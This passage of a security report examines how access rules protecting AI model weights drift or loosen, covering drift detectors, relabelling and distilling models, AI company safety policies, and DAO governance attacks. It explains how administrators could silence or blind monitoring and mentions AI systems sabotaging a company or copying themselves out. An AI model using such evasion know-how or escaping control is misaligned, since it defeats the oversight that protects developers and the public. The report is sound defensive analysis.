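Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, measured the delay in the accounts of Tracebit, an intrusion detection company. The average was about two and a half minutes, and 99% of events arrived within just over five minutes. The slowest took more than 16 hours. In regions with little activity, nearly every event took five minutes, so Cox suggested that an attacker who wanted more time might choose one of those regions.

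Even a five-minute delay in an alert could matter. If the weights take up one terabyte and the connection carries ten gigabits a second, copying them takes about 13 minutes. An alert after five minutes leaves someone about eight minutes to read it, understand it and cut off access.

Event streams can also miss changes or show them out of order. CloudTrail delivers only the events that match the customer's settings, and AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* says that events don't appear in any specific order. If an administrator lowers a threshold from three to one and then restores it, a program that assumes the events are in order could report that the threshold is still one. A new stream also won't show grants that predate it. A developer therefore needs scans to find old grants and an event stream to detect brief ones.

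### Inferring rule changes from access logs

Another approach is to look at which requests succeed. *Towards Continuous Access Control Validation and Forensics* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) presents P-DIFF, a tool that infers access rules from logs of who requested what and whether the system allowed it. When the result of a request doesn't match those rules, P-DIFF prompts an administrator to check whether the change was intended.

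P-DIFF has to work out whether one rule changed or several different rules apply. Suppose a log shows these four answers in order:

```
page 1 denied, page 2 denied, page 1 allowed, page 2 allowed
```

A single rule covering both pages would have changed once, while separate rules would require two changes. P-DIFF selects the explanation with fewer changes, so it infers that someone opened the whole folder. If page 1 had gone from denied to allowed before anyone requested page 2, and page 2 had then gone from denied to allowed, a single rule would have had to change three times, so P-DIFF would infer two separate rules.

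Xiang and colleagues tested P-DIFF on logs from five systems. It detected 93 of 99 rule changes and raised 12 false alarms. Only the 25 changes at Wikipedia were real, and P-DIFF found all of them. The researchers generated the other 74 at random and altered the recorded answers to match. In a separate test, P-DIFF traced 283 of 303 suspicious accesses to the change that had allowed them.

Because P-DIFF analyzes the outcomes of access requests, it can detect new access whether it came from an edited rule, a changed label or a new group member. But it can detect a new permission only after someone uses it, and the first use of a new permission to read model weights might be the theft itself. Most of its misses involved rarely accessed objects, and a stored copy of the weights could be one of these. It also wouldn't detect Omar's indirect route, because the log would show the backup role reading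 the weights as it does every night.

### Reversing drift or alerting someone

Once a detector finds drift, software can restore the written rule automatically or alert a person. Automatic restoration removes an unauthorised permission sooner, even when no staff are on duty. But Argo CD, a tool that makes live systems match their configuration files, leaves it off by default, according to its *Automated Sync Policy*.

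The live change may be an urgent fix. In another of AWS's examples, an engineer ends an outage by raising a program's memory from 128 to 512 megabytes. A colleague who doesn't know this later changes the memory setting in the file to 256. Applying the file would halve the program's memory and could bring the outage back. HashiCorp's *Manage resource drift* warns that making a system match its file again can also unintentionally destroy or recreate resources.

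Reversal can even help an attacker who has changed the written rules. Suppose a spy persuades a reviewer to approve a rule that lets a contractor read the weights. The engineer on call sees the contractor downloading them and removes the permission by hand. The reversal program treats that removal as drift and restores the contractor's access.

A developer could have a program reverse live changes that add access to the weights, but only send an alert about changes that remove it. This would quickly remove access that the written rules don't list and leave an engineer's emergency block in place. Fixes that need extra access would have to go through an approved emergency path, or the program would reverse them too.

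Alerts work only if people read them. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, tested a filter called tfdrift on 62 changes introduced into a test environment. Showing only the more serious changes cut alerts by 73%, to 17, and still included seven of the eight security changes. The paper reports this as 94%, but seven out of eight is 87.5%, and eight changes are too few to give a reliable rate.

The way tfdrift ranks changes could be a bigger problem for access rules, because it puts tags and labels in the lowest tier. The filter would therefore hide an alert that someone had relabelled the weights from "restricted" to "internal". A developer whose rules depend on labels would need to edit the ranking, which tfdrift allows.

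Some tools update the files to match the live system instead. Yang and colleagues built one called NSync, in which an AI model reads the change events, infers what the engineer was trying to do and edits the files. Across 372 test cases, it succeeded on the first attempt 80% of the time and within three attempts 97% of the time, compared with 49% and 71% for a general-purpose AI agent.

That could save a lot of work on ordinary infrastructure, but NSync is built on the assumption that every lasting live change belongs in the files. Applied to access rules, it could turn an unauthorised grant into an official one, and later comparisons would show no mismatch. NSync also discards changes that cancel out, such as attaching something and then detaching it. A security team would want to know about a permission that existed for only ten minutes, because someone could have used it to copy part of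 the weights.

A repair tool would be safer if it submitted its edits for ordinary review. *InfraFix* (2025), which describes a tool that repairs infrastructure scripts written for different systems, lists this kind of submission among the tool's planned improvements.

### What a clean comparison proves

If a comparison finds no differences, the live settings it read matched the files at that time. The files may still be wrong, since a properly approved change that loosens the rules creates no difference between the files and the live settings. The comparison would also miss Omar's route through the backup program, because that route uses only permissions the files already grant.

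A scan may also cover less than its result suggests. In Bhagvanthakur's test environment, 80% of the workspaces, each a separately managed set of resources, failed to scan at first because variable files were missing, and 15% still failed after a fix. A report of "no drift" should therefore list everything the scan couldn't read.

Faulty tools can hide a problem. When Abuzakuk and colleagues gave an AI agent a monitoring tool that silently returned blank results, the agent's success rate at detecting faults in a cloud system fell from 50% to 40%. Their system, RIVA, must check each property in two different ways before reaching a conclusion. Across all tasks, RIVA succeeded 50.0% of the time with a faulty tool, compared with 27.3% for the ordinary agent.

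The ordinary agent scored only 28.0% when every tool worked, so most of RIVA's advantage probably came from dividing the work between two agents. The tasks also involved general faults, not permission changes. Still, a permission scanner should treat a blank answer as "unknown", not as "nobody has access".

### Permissions that nobody uses

Live permissions can match the written rules exactly and still be far broader than necessary. Yeboah-Duako and Datta counted 538,390 granted permissions in the open-source AWS applications they studied, but only 1,896 that the code appeared to require. Applications with very broad grants inflate the total. The median application had nine permissions and appeared to need one. The study estimated these needs from the code and did not observe the applications in use.

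Vendors that sell products to address the problem publish more dramatic figures. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) covered 2.4 million workers. It reports that 96 in 100 workers took no action in most applications over 90 days, while the others used 17% of their permissions. If everyone had the same number of permissions, less than 1% would have been in use, not the 4% that the headline implies. Oso, Cyera's partner in the study, repeats the 4% figure in its *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026). An older vendor report, Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, put the share of permissions used at 1%. These figures all suggest a large surplus, but they're too loosely defined to measure it.

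Unused permissions are a risk because anyone who takes over an account can use them. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that uses access logs to narrow the policies attached to AWS roles. The tool took less than a minute per role, and the narrower policies also allowed legitimate requests that the researchers had held back for testing. Wu, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) proposed a similar tool, Restricter, which tightens each rule that grants access.

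Logs are an imperfect guide to what people need. A permission used only to recover from a rare disaster might not appear in them, so a tool that relies on the logs could remove it. If an intruder was active while the system collected the logs, the intruder's access could look necessary.

### Who controls the detector

An administrator who can change live permissions may also be able to disable the alerts meant to detect such changes. AWS lets customers stop or delete the CloudTrail logging that their alerts depend on. The last 90 days of account activity remain visible, which helps an investigator who already knows to look but doesn't alert anyone to the change.

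There are less obvious ways to keep anyone from seeing drift alerts. Tfdrift has an ignore file for expected changes, and one extra line in it could hide every edit to the approver group. An administrator could also send the alerts to an unused mailbox, or remove the detector's right to read the settings that matter.

The developer could run the detector from a separate account with read-only access, and give control of the detector to people who can't edit live permissions. Changes to the detector's ignore file, schedule and alert recipients should need as many approvals as changes to the access rules. Protected logs would help the team work out what happened during any gap in detection.

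The administrator might still be able to cut off the detector's access to the live system. To reveal this, the detector could regularly send an outside system confirmation that it had read every setting on its list, and a missing confirmation would trigger an alarm. The team could also add a harmless, unlisted grant at an unannounced time and measure how long the alert takes to arrive. Whoever receives the alert needs the authority to cut off access at once, even if the person who made the change is senior to them.

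## Loosening by small approved changes and by reclassifying models

Protection can weaken even if a developer's live permissions match its written rules exactly, because the rules themselves can loosen with every approval properly given. People may approve a long series of small changes, each reasonable compared with the previous version, or they may leave a rule unchanged and reclassify a model so that the rule no longer covers it.

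### How small changes add up

Suppose 20 people at the hypothetical developer have access to a restricted model, and that number grows by 5% a month. After three years, about 116 people will have access (20 × 1.05³⁶).

| Month | People with access | Added that month | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 36 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 24 | 65 | 3 | 3.2 times |
| 36 | 116 | 5 or 6 | 5.8 times |

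No reviewer sees a request for more than six names. If each person has a 1% chance of misusing their access in a given year, the invented figure used earlier, the chance that at least one person does so that year rises from 18% to 69%.

The risk depends on the number of people on the list, not their share of staff. It can therefore rise even if every addition has a good reason, such as a new hire or a colleague on leave, and the company grows as fast as the list.

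Published safety policies can loosen in the same way. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and found that it had finished one set of model evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months because, Anthropic said, the shorter one made teams test often instead of testing well. It also dropped a required sixfold safety buffer because the company's methods couldn't predict such a margin with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, but the changes also moved the policy closer to what the company had managed to do.

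### Fixed baselines, budgets and expiry dates

One remedy is to compare each change with a fixed baseline, such as the access list on a particular date. If the developer requires a larger group's approval once the list has doubled from 20, the requirement takes effect in month 15. Resetting the baseline every year would prevent the requirement from ever taking effect, because the list grows by only 80% a year and so never doubles between resets. Resetting the baseline should therefore need the larger group's approval too.

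Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires each Risk Report, a periodic assessment of how dangerous the company's models are, to cover noteworthy changes in safeguards since the previous report, three to six months earlier. A series of changes that are each too small to be noteworthy might therefore never appear. Outsiders can more easily track changes to the policy itself, because Anthropic keeps every version since 2023 online. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* also preserves the original wording of safety goals that the company has completed or meaningfully modified.

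A second remedy is a budget for total loosening. If the list could grow by only six people a year without the larger group's approval, it would reach at most 38 after three years. A budget also limits how much someone can loosen the rules by splitting a large change into small ones. Choosing what to count is difficult because a person who can read test results poses much less risk than one who can export the weights. The developer could assign each permission points according to its risk, but it would then have to control who sets the points.

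With an expiry date, access ends unless someone renews it. If expiry removed 3% of the list each month, net growth would fall from 5% to 2%, and the list would reach about 41 people instead of 116. The developer would need to warn people before their access ended, or an engineer might lose it during an outage.

Periodic re-approval goes further because it requires someone to justify the whole list again. It can easily become a formality, since a manager who receives 116 familiar names and an "approve all" button will probably approve them all. Removing everyone whose manager doesn't give a current reason would work better. Of these remedies, expiry is probably the most dependable for individual permissions because it doesn't rely on anyone noticing a problem. It does little about permanent rule changes, and the developer needs the fixed baseline for those.

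### Taking a model out of a rule's scope

The hypothetical developer requires three approvals to read any model labelled "restricted". A team that finds this too slow could avoid it in several ways without editing the rule:

- Register a new model as a "research prototype", a category the rule doesn't cover, and leave it there as the model improves.
- Fine-tune a restricted model, which means training it a little further, and save the result under a new name without the label. The copy may keep most of the original's abilities.
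- Distil the model by training a smaller one to imitate its answers. The smaller model has its own weights, so a rule protecting the original file doesn't cover it.
- Test the model and conclude that it falls below the level of capability at which the label applies.

All of these can be legitimate. Most prototypes are harmless, and a distilled model may be much weaker than the original. Restricting every derivative would also slow research and give staff more reason to avoid the rules.

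A test can underestimate a model's abilities if the testers don't do enough to draw out its best performance. In its 2024 review, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for doing this, such as asking the model to reason step by step, though it thought a large underestimate unlikely. OpenAI treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, which keeps the protections in place while there is doubt.

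In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Anthropic had made this classification matter less by promising earlier to report on the sabotage potential of every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published such a report for Opus 4.6.

A misapplied category can also remove protection by accident. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use switched off the filters and the logging of suspicious exchanges on platforms where contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they had been vetted by outside vendors, many with weak screening.

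Anthropic's policy at the time allowed lighter safeguards for internal use and trusted users, but required access controls and monitoring instead. The contractors got the lighter safeguards without adequate monitoring. When Anthropic later searched the conversations, it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Its own teams had produced 757 of these, and deliberate safety testing accounted for all but 62 of the rest. The rule for outside users stayed the same throughout.

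### System Z and tranquility

Computer scientists were already arguing about relabelling in the 1980s. The Bell-LaPadula model, developed for the US military in the 1970s, gives every person and file a security level. People may not read files above their own level or write to files below it, since writing to a lower-level file could leak secrets. Under the model, a system is secure if it starts in a state that obeys these rules and every change leads to another such state.

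John McLean's hypothetical System Z meets this definition while protecting nothing. Whenever anyone asks for access to any file, it does two things:

1. It lowers every person and every file to the lowest level.
2. It grants the request.

Suppose a researcher with a low clearance asks to read restricted weights. After the first step, the researcher and the weights are on the same level, so the researcher can read the weights without breaking either rule. Everyone can now read everything, yet an auditor who checked the system before and after the request would find no violation, because the definition limits which states are allowed but not who may change the labels between states.

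The standard answer is to add a condition called tranquility. Under strong tranquility, labels can't change while the system is running. Under weak tranquility, they can change only in ways that don't violate the security policy. System Z fails the strong version. It fails the weak version only if someone has written into the policy which label changes are acceptable.

Strong tranquility would be too rigid for an AI developer, which may need to lower a model's label before releasing it. A practical form of weak tranquility would treat lowering a label as granting access to everyone who gains it. If 800 employees can read models labelled "internal", relabelling the restricted weights as "internal" would amount to 800 grants of access and should need at least as many approvals as a single grant.

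### Who may declassify a document

The US government has detailed rules on who may lower a label. President Obama signed Executive Order 13526 in December 2009, and it still governed classified national security information in 2025. It allows four kinds of official to declassify information:

- the official who originally classified it, if still in the same post
- that official's successor
- a supervisor of either
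- someone to whom the agency that classified it has given this authority in writing

The first three must also have the authority to classify information in the first place. Clearance to read a document doesn't include the right to declassify it. A developer can likewise give people access to model weights without giving them the right to relabel those weights.

The order also requires anyone who paraphrases or summarises classified material in a new document to carry over the relevant markings. Under a similar rule, a fine-tuned or distilled model would start with its parent's label and keep it until someone with the right authority lowered it. This would close the second and third routes in the list above, provided the developer recorded which model each copy came from.

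In other respects the order is a poor template. One official can declassify a document alone, and supervisors have the same power, so they can overrule a reluctant subordinate. The order also makes most secrets expire, normally within 25 years, because governments tend to keep too much secret for too long. A developer protecting model weights has more reason to let exemptions expire instead, so that a "research prototype" becomes restricted after, say, 90 days unless someone justifies the exemption again.

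### Which insiders Anthropic's standard covers

Anthropic's best-documented change of scope concerned people rather than models. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard specified which attackers its protections for model weights had to withstand. Until May 2025, the only insiders it explicitly excluded from that requirement were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly capable employees working for a government or under pressure from one. Version 2.2 of the policy, effective on 14 May, excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones.

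Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who had or could request access to systems that process model weights. The standard still covered other employees, but it no longer required protection against these insiders, who were best placed to steal the weights.

Anthropic activated the standard eight days later, when it released Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that the company had lowered the requirement just before having to meet it. People also disagreed about how many insiders the exclusion covered. One critic had assumed 50 to 100, but estimated 2,000 to 3,000 if the exclusion also covered staff at the cloud companies whose machines run the models.

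Anthropic described the change as a "minor revision" to a footnote. In its changelog, it gave two reasons, one for each danger the standard addressed. The first danger was that many people might use an unguarded model to make weapons. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little risk. The second danger was that AI systems might sabotage the company from within, which doesn't generally require stealing the weights.

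The second reason is sound but limited. The first is weaker, because a single thief could publish the weights and give everyone an unguarded model. How much that matters depends on how likely an employee is to do so, and the changelog gives no estimate. It also doesn't explain why the change came a week before the standard took effect. The timing is consistent with Greenblatt's criticism, but also with the company checking the wording carefully because it was about to rely on it.

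Later versions didn't restore the old requirement. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy's February 2026 rewrite, the first version committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. The rewrite separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Protection against the most privileged insiders is now only an industry-wide recommendation. Anthropic now promises to keep its protections at least as robust, which is a fixed baseline of the kind described above, but it made that promise after the exclusion.

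Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, criticised Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. He also objected that a separate compliance framework contained no binding provisions on models used inside the company. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic also argues more broadly that the world could become less safe if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue. That is a serious reason to change a commitment to pause, but it is less relevant to whether a company should protect its weights from its own staff.

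### Thresholds that move

A change to a threshold can reclassify several models at once. Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since the February 2026 rewrite. In April it clarified that doubling the rate of progress referred to AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it decided that the threshold wouldn't be crossed if AI sped up research dramatically but other factors kept overall progress constant. Anthropic explained that it wanted to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement and had found this hard to define.

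In May 2026 Anthropic also revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new wording covers only whether AI can replace scarce human experts, and worries that this leaves out other routes to such weapons. Anthropic said it made the change to track the threat it was most concerned about.

Mowshowitz expects a leading developer to change its threshold, or find another way around it, if a model crosses it in a seemingly harmless way. He also expects developers to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He would allow some loosening, because rules that can never be relaxed can't start out strict, but he wants a much higher bar for loosening when a particular model is about to cross the threshold. A developer could set that higher bar by judging each model by the thresholds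 in force when its testing began. Google Cloud's approval service already applies a similar rule, under which a waiting request keeps the number of required approvals that was in force when it was made.

Scope can also widen again. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the October 2024 version, pointed out that the policy had once aimed at "containment", which included stopping a model from copying itself out of the company, but that the new version addressed only security. By August 2026, Anthropic's Risk Report included a model's escape among the dangers it assessed.

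### How the frameworks treat internal models

A model that a company uses but doesn't sell may fall outside rules written for products. OpenAI applies the risk assessments in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to released models and "in some cases" to models it uses internally, where the risk comes from circumventing oversight. That description might not cover an employee's misuse of an internal model if the employee didn't evade oversight. California's SB 53 is broader, since it requires developers to address catastrophic risk from internal use and lists circumvention of oversight as one example.

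The framework's coverage also depends on legal definitions based on computing power. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used in later fine-tuning, and EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk. A distilled model could fall below both thresholds while keeping a dangerous ability. The innocent explanation for using these definitions is that OpenAI wrote the framework to comply with those laws. Its older *Preparedness Framework* doesn't depend on the legal thresholds and can cover models that the newer one leaves out.

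Under the older framework, a model's category determines when it needs safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and also during development for those with "Critical" capability. Moving a model from "Critical" to "High" would therefore remove the requirement for safeguards during development.

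In the same update, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework, saying that usage rules and misuse investigations would deal with it. A year later, OpenAI included harmful manipulation, a closely related risk, in its governance framework, though it called its approach exploratory. The EU code that the governance framework follows requires developers to consider that risk, so the code in effect brought back a subject that OpenAI had moved elsewhere.

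Anthropic must include an internal model in its Risk Reports if it decides that the model poses significantly greater risks than those already covered. This leaves much to the company's judgement, but it has set a rule that any model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research counts. The August 2026 report covered "Model 2", which was somewhat more capable than Anthropic's best public model, even though the company had no plans to release it.

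### What a version history can't show

Version histories record changes to a company's promises, not its practice. While the filters were off for contractors, Anthropic published at least two new versions of its policy that didn't mention the problem, presumably because the company hadn't found it. The public learned of it from the August Risk Report. Practice can also be stricter than the text, so the exclusion of sophisticated insiders in 2025 doesn't prove that Anthropic removed any control on its staff.

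Outside reviewers may not see much more. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers work for METR, which evaluates AI models. Anthropic could redact or veto the review, though it made no redactions. The reviewers could judge the company's reasoning, but they couldn't check how many people had access to a model or whether its label was right. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

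Anthropic is also working on the gap between categories and practice. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls, still being built in August 2026, that are meant to prevent employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections. An outside reviewer could test such controls by asking for a list of every model derived from a restricted one, with its current label, any earlier labels and the person who approved each change. If the list also included the number of people with access on a fixed date each year, it would show growth from 20 to 116 without naming anyone.

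## Delays and stronger votes in blockchain governance

Anyone can inspect how a blockchain project changes its rules, whereas outside reviewers of an AI company see only what the company shows them. A blockchain is a shared record that many independent computers keep and check. Some blockchains also run programs, called smart contracts, that hold and move money. People with a stake in such a program often change it by voting as members of a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). They usually get votes by holding tokens, which anyone can buy.

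DAOs make good test cases because their rules are public code and the blockchain records changes to them. When someone empties a DAO's treasury, outsiders can usually work out how much was taken and which rule allowed it. Failures also cost money, and *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, cites an estimate that DAOs controlled more than $30 billion.

### From proposal to execution

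Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, compared the rules of 48 large DAOs. Half of them vote on the blockchain itself, where a change typically goes through five steps:

1. Propose: a member with enough tokens submits a description of the change and the code that will carry it out.
2. Vote: members vote, usually over several days. The change needs a majority and a quorum, which is a minimum number of votes.
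3. Queue: the software checks the result and moves an approved change into a holding program called a timelock.
4. Wait: the change stays there for a fixed period, the activation delay.
5. Execute: anyone can tell the software to run the code.

In 11 of the 24 DAOs that vote this way, a named authority can cancel a change before the last step, and in nine the proposer can. Many also let anyone cancel a proposal if the proposer no longer has enough tokens to make one. Aave, a lending service, has cancelled nine proposals after they passed.

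Nine of these 24 DAOs have no activation delay, and the rest have delays of one to three days. The DAOs that hold votes off the blockchain rely on a trusted group to carry out the result, and that group can block a change by not acting.

### When a delay helps

A delay gives people time to stop a change or to take their money out before it happens. They can stop it only if someone has the power to cancel and this holds:

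```
time to notice + time to decide + time to cancel  <  delay
```

Suppose the hypothetical developer delays any loosening of its access rules by 48 hours. At six on a Friday evening, an administrator queues a change that cuts the required approvals from three to one. If nobody checks the queue until Monday morning, the change will have been in force since Sunday evening. Daniel Rhyne's scheduled tasks went unnoticed on a holiday weekend in much the same way.

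ENS, which gives blockchain addresses readable names, waited two days before carrying out approved changes. That was too short for members to cancel a change, because they could do so only by passing another proposal, and in Feichtinger and colleagues' data an ENS vote lasted more than six days. ENS DAO noted that a cancellation had to go through the same process as a malicious proposal. As a stopgap, it delegated 3.8 million votes to a program that could only vote against proposals. In July 2024 it gave a separate council the power to cancel approved changes.

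The lending service Compound had a delay, but no outside party could cancel a proposal. That same month, a group that had bought large numbers of tokens won a Compound vote by fewer than 50,000 votes. About 82% of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes, too late for opponents to respond. Compound later appointed someone who could veto proposals. Other DAOs guard against late votes directly. Three in Pahari and colleagues' study extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late, and on the last day of voting, Lido accepts only votes against a proposal.

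### Beanstalk's emergency route

Beanstalk ran a stablecoin, a token meant to keep a steady price. Halborn's *Explained* reports that its emergency route let a two-thirds vote enact a change after 24 hours, without the standard process. On 17 April 2022, an attacker used this route to take about $182 million and kept about $76 million of it.

CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* explains that the attacker submitted a proposal and waited out the 24-hour delay. The attacker then borrowed about $1 billion through a flash loan, which is taken out and repaid within a single transaction. With that money, the attacker held more than two-thirds of the votes for long enough to approve the proposal and execute it at once.

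Beanstalk had a 24-hour delay and a demanding vote, but the delay came before the vote. During the delay, the attacker didn't yet have the votes and presented the proposal as a donation to Ukraine. Once the attacker had the votes, there was no time left to respond. A higher threshold might not have helped, because the attacker could have tried to borrow more to get more votes. At an AI company, someone who controls several approvers' accounts would have a similar advantage.

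### Tornado Cash's replaced code

Tornado Cash is a service that obscures where cryptocurrency came from. In May 2023, an attacker submitted a proposal that looked like one its members had already accepted. After members approved it, the attacker used a self-destruct function in the proposal to delete the approved code and replace it with different code, which gave the attacker control of the voting system. Blockworks' *Hijacker's Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* noted that members hadn't voted for the code that ran.

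Fortune's *Hacker drained 1 million dollars from Tornado Cash governance system* (2023) put the loss at more than $1 million, while Behnke (2023), in *Explained*, counted 483,000 tokens worth about $2.2 million. The attacker then proposed handing control back, and members approved the proposal on 26 May.

A longer delay wouldn't have helped anyone who checked only the original code. The software needed to run only the exact code that members had approved, including any programs that code relied on. Access rules can have the same weakness. If approvers agree to give the evaluation team access to the weights, someone could add a person to the team during the delay. The approval should therefore cover a fixed list of people, or adding someone should restart the delay.

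### Drift's missing delay

Drift is an exchange on the Solana blockchain. On 1 April 2026, attackers took control of it and stole about $285 million, according to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026). Drift later put the total at $295 million. Drift's Security Council had five members, and any two could approve an administrative action, which then took effect immediately.

The attackers had prepared for months. *Inside the Drift Exploit* (Choudhury, 2026) describes how people posing as a trading firm met Drift's staff at conferences and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. Two council members were apparently misled into signing approvals in advance. A Solana feature called a durable nonce kept these signatures valid indefinitely, whereas an ordinary transaction expires within minutes. On 27 March, Drift reorganised the council because a member had changed. This invalidated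 the signatures, but the attackers had new ones by 30 March.

TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* states that the reorganisation also removed Drift's activation delay. Choudhury agrees and describes the earlier delay as "typically 24 to 72 hours", which sounds more like industry practice than Drift's own setting. BlockSec confirms only that the delay was zero at the time of the attack. I think Drift probably removed a delay, but neither TRM Labs nor Choudhury gives the exact earlier setting.

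Once in control, the attackers made a nearly worthless token count as collateral, supplied their own price for it and raised the withdrawal limits. They then made 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes. *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit* (c4lvin, 2026) reports that Drift's first public warning came about two hours after the attack began. A one-day delay would have given the team ample time to respond, but only if someone had been watching the queue of pending changes. The team may have noticed the attack only because money was leaving, and none would have left during the delay.

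c4lvin also criticises Drift for letting an administrator change the collateral rules, the price source and the withdrawal limits in one transaction. A separate delay on raising the limits could have slowed the theft even after the attackers gained control. In Drift's *Recovery plan for affected users*, the company makes delays on sensitive actions a condition of reopening. It also reports that Wormhole, a service that moves assets between blockchains, held up two of the thieves' transfers until late July.

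If one approved change can set the delay to zero, an attacker can make that change first. A proposal to shorten the delay should therefore have to wait out the current delay.

### Attacks that people had time to stop

On 16 November 2023, an attacker spent ten hours buying tokens in Indexed Finance, a portfolio management project, and proposed taking control of its remaining assets. One of the founders had time to call on members to vote against the proposal, and they narrowly defeated it.

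On 21 November, expecting another attempt, members proposed moving the assets to a program that nobody controlled, which would lock them away forever. The next day, a second attacker made a proposal like the first attacker's and had too many tokens for the members to outvote. But the members' proposal would take effect first and leave the attacker with nothing. The two sides negotiated through messages attached to blockchain transactions, and the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000. Feichtinger and colleagues attribute the escape to luck and unorthodox proposals, since the first attacker had bought too few tokens and the members' best defence against the second was threatening to lock away their own assets.

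At Venus, a majority of votes backed a proposal to take control of the treasury, but the party with veto power cancelled it. Yuan Finance also had a party with veto power, but it didn't cancel a malicious proposal, and the attack succeeded.

### Councils that can only cancel

Giving a small group emergency powers creates another target for attackers. ENS reduced this risk by limiting what its council can do. According to ENS, the council can cancel a proposal waiting in the timelock, but it can't use that position to submit proposals, edit them or move money from the treasury. Someone who took over the council could block good changes, but this is much less serious than what Beanstalk's emergency route allowed.

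In July 2026, ENS raised the number of council members who must agree to a cancellation from four of eight to five of eight. This makes the power to cancel harder to abuse but harder to use in time. If each member has a 70% chance of being reachable within the two-day delay, fewer than four members would be reachable about 6% of the time, and fewer than five about 19% of the time. A developer that makes rules easy to tighten should require fewer people to stop a change than to approve one.

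The council's power also expires after two years, and only a vote of the DAO can extend it, as avsa.eth explained in *Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)*. This prevents the council from keeping itself in office, but it also lets large voters end the check it provides. The Defiant's *ENS community member proposes dissolving DAO after founder blocks security council renewal* reported that ENS's founder, Nick Johnson, cast the deciding votes against renewal in 2026. One delegate argued that the company behind ENS had captured the DAO.

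The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council* reported that Johnson himself then proposed a newly elected council. ENS DAO gave the new council a tighter mandate and a way to remove members who exceed it, so Johnson may have wanted to improve the check. Even so, an AI developer shouldn't let a check on its leadership expire unless someone outside the leadership can renew it.

### Asking more for changes to the rules

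Some DAOs require more than a simple majority. Aave's proposals, for example, must win by at least 80,000 votes. Others give members more time. In Feichtinger and colleagues' 2024 data, proposals on Arbitrum, a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, waited about three days before a vote that lasted about 14 days. This schedule gives opponents time to organise but is far too slow for an urgent repair, so such projects also want an emergency route.

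*Write-Domain Separation and Non-Custodial Enforcement* (2026) proposes a design for financial agreements in which changes to the system's settings need at least five of nine approvals and wait at least seven days. Each agreement keeps the settings that were in force when it began, so even a properly approved change can't weaken it. A stricter version makes the rules permanent so that attackers can't change them. The developers can then fix a bug only by starting a new system, which might strand some existing agreements in the old one.

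Google Cloud's approval service protects waiting requests in a similar way, but someone who lowered the threshold could simply submit a new request.

### What studies of attacks have found

Feichtinger and colleagues collected 28 attacks on blockchain governance. Half involved someone gaining control of a large number of tokens, nine exploited people or the websites they used to vote, nine exploited faulty code or connected services, and four involved bribery. Some attacks combined several methods. Security audits focused almost entirely on code, so they would have missed most of these problems.

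Low turnout makes buying votes cheaper. In a study of 26 DAOs, only about 5% of all tokens took part in a typical vote. In March 2026, someone spent $1,808 on tokens and took 11 minutes to submit a proposal to take over the lending service Moonwell, according to DL News' *How an attacker spent just $1,808*. The proposal put about $1.08 million at risk, according to The Block's *DeFi lender Moonwell faces governance attack* (2026).

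Pahari and colleagues reviewed the same 28 incidents and concluded that better voting rules would have prevented 16. Ten of these involved buying or borrowing votes, and five of the ten failed. In each failed attack, a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. That supports having such a party, though ten attacks are a small sample, and DAOs that have one may also be better run in other ways. Indexed Finance stopped its attackers without one.

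The 2026 study also found that 15 of the 48 DAOs still had nobody who could stop a malicious proposal. Seven of those 15 also let people buy votes and cast them at the last minute, as Compound's attackers had done.

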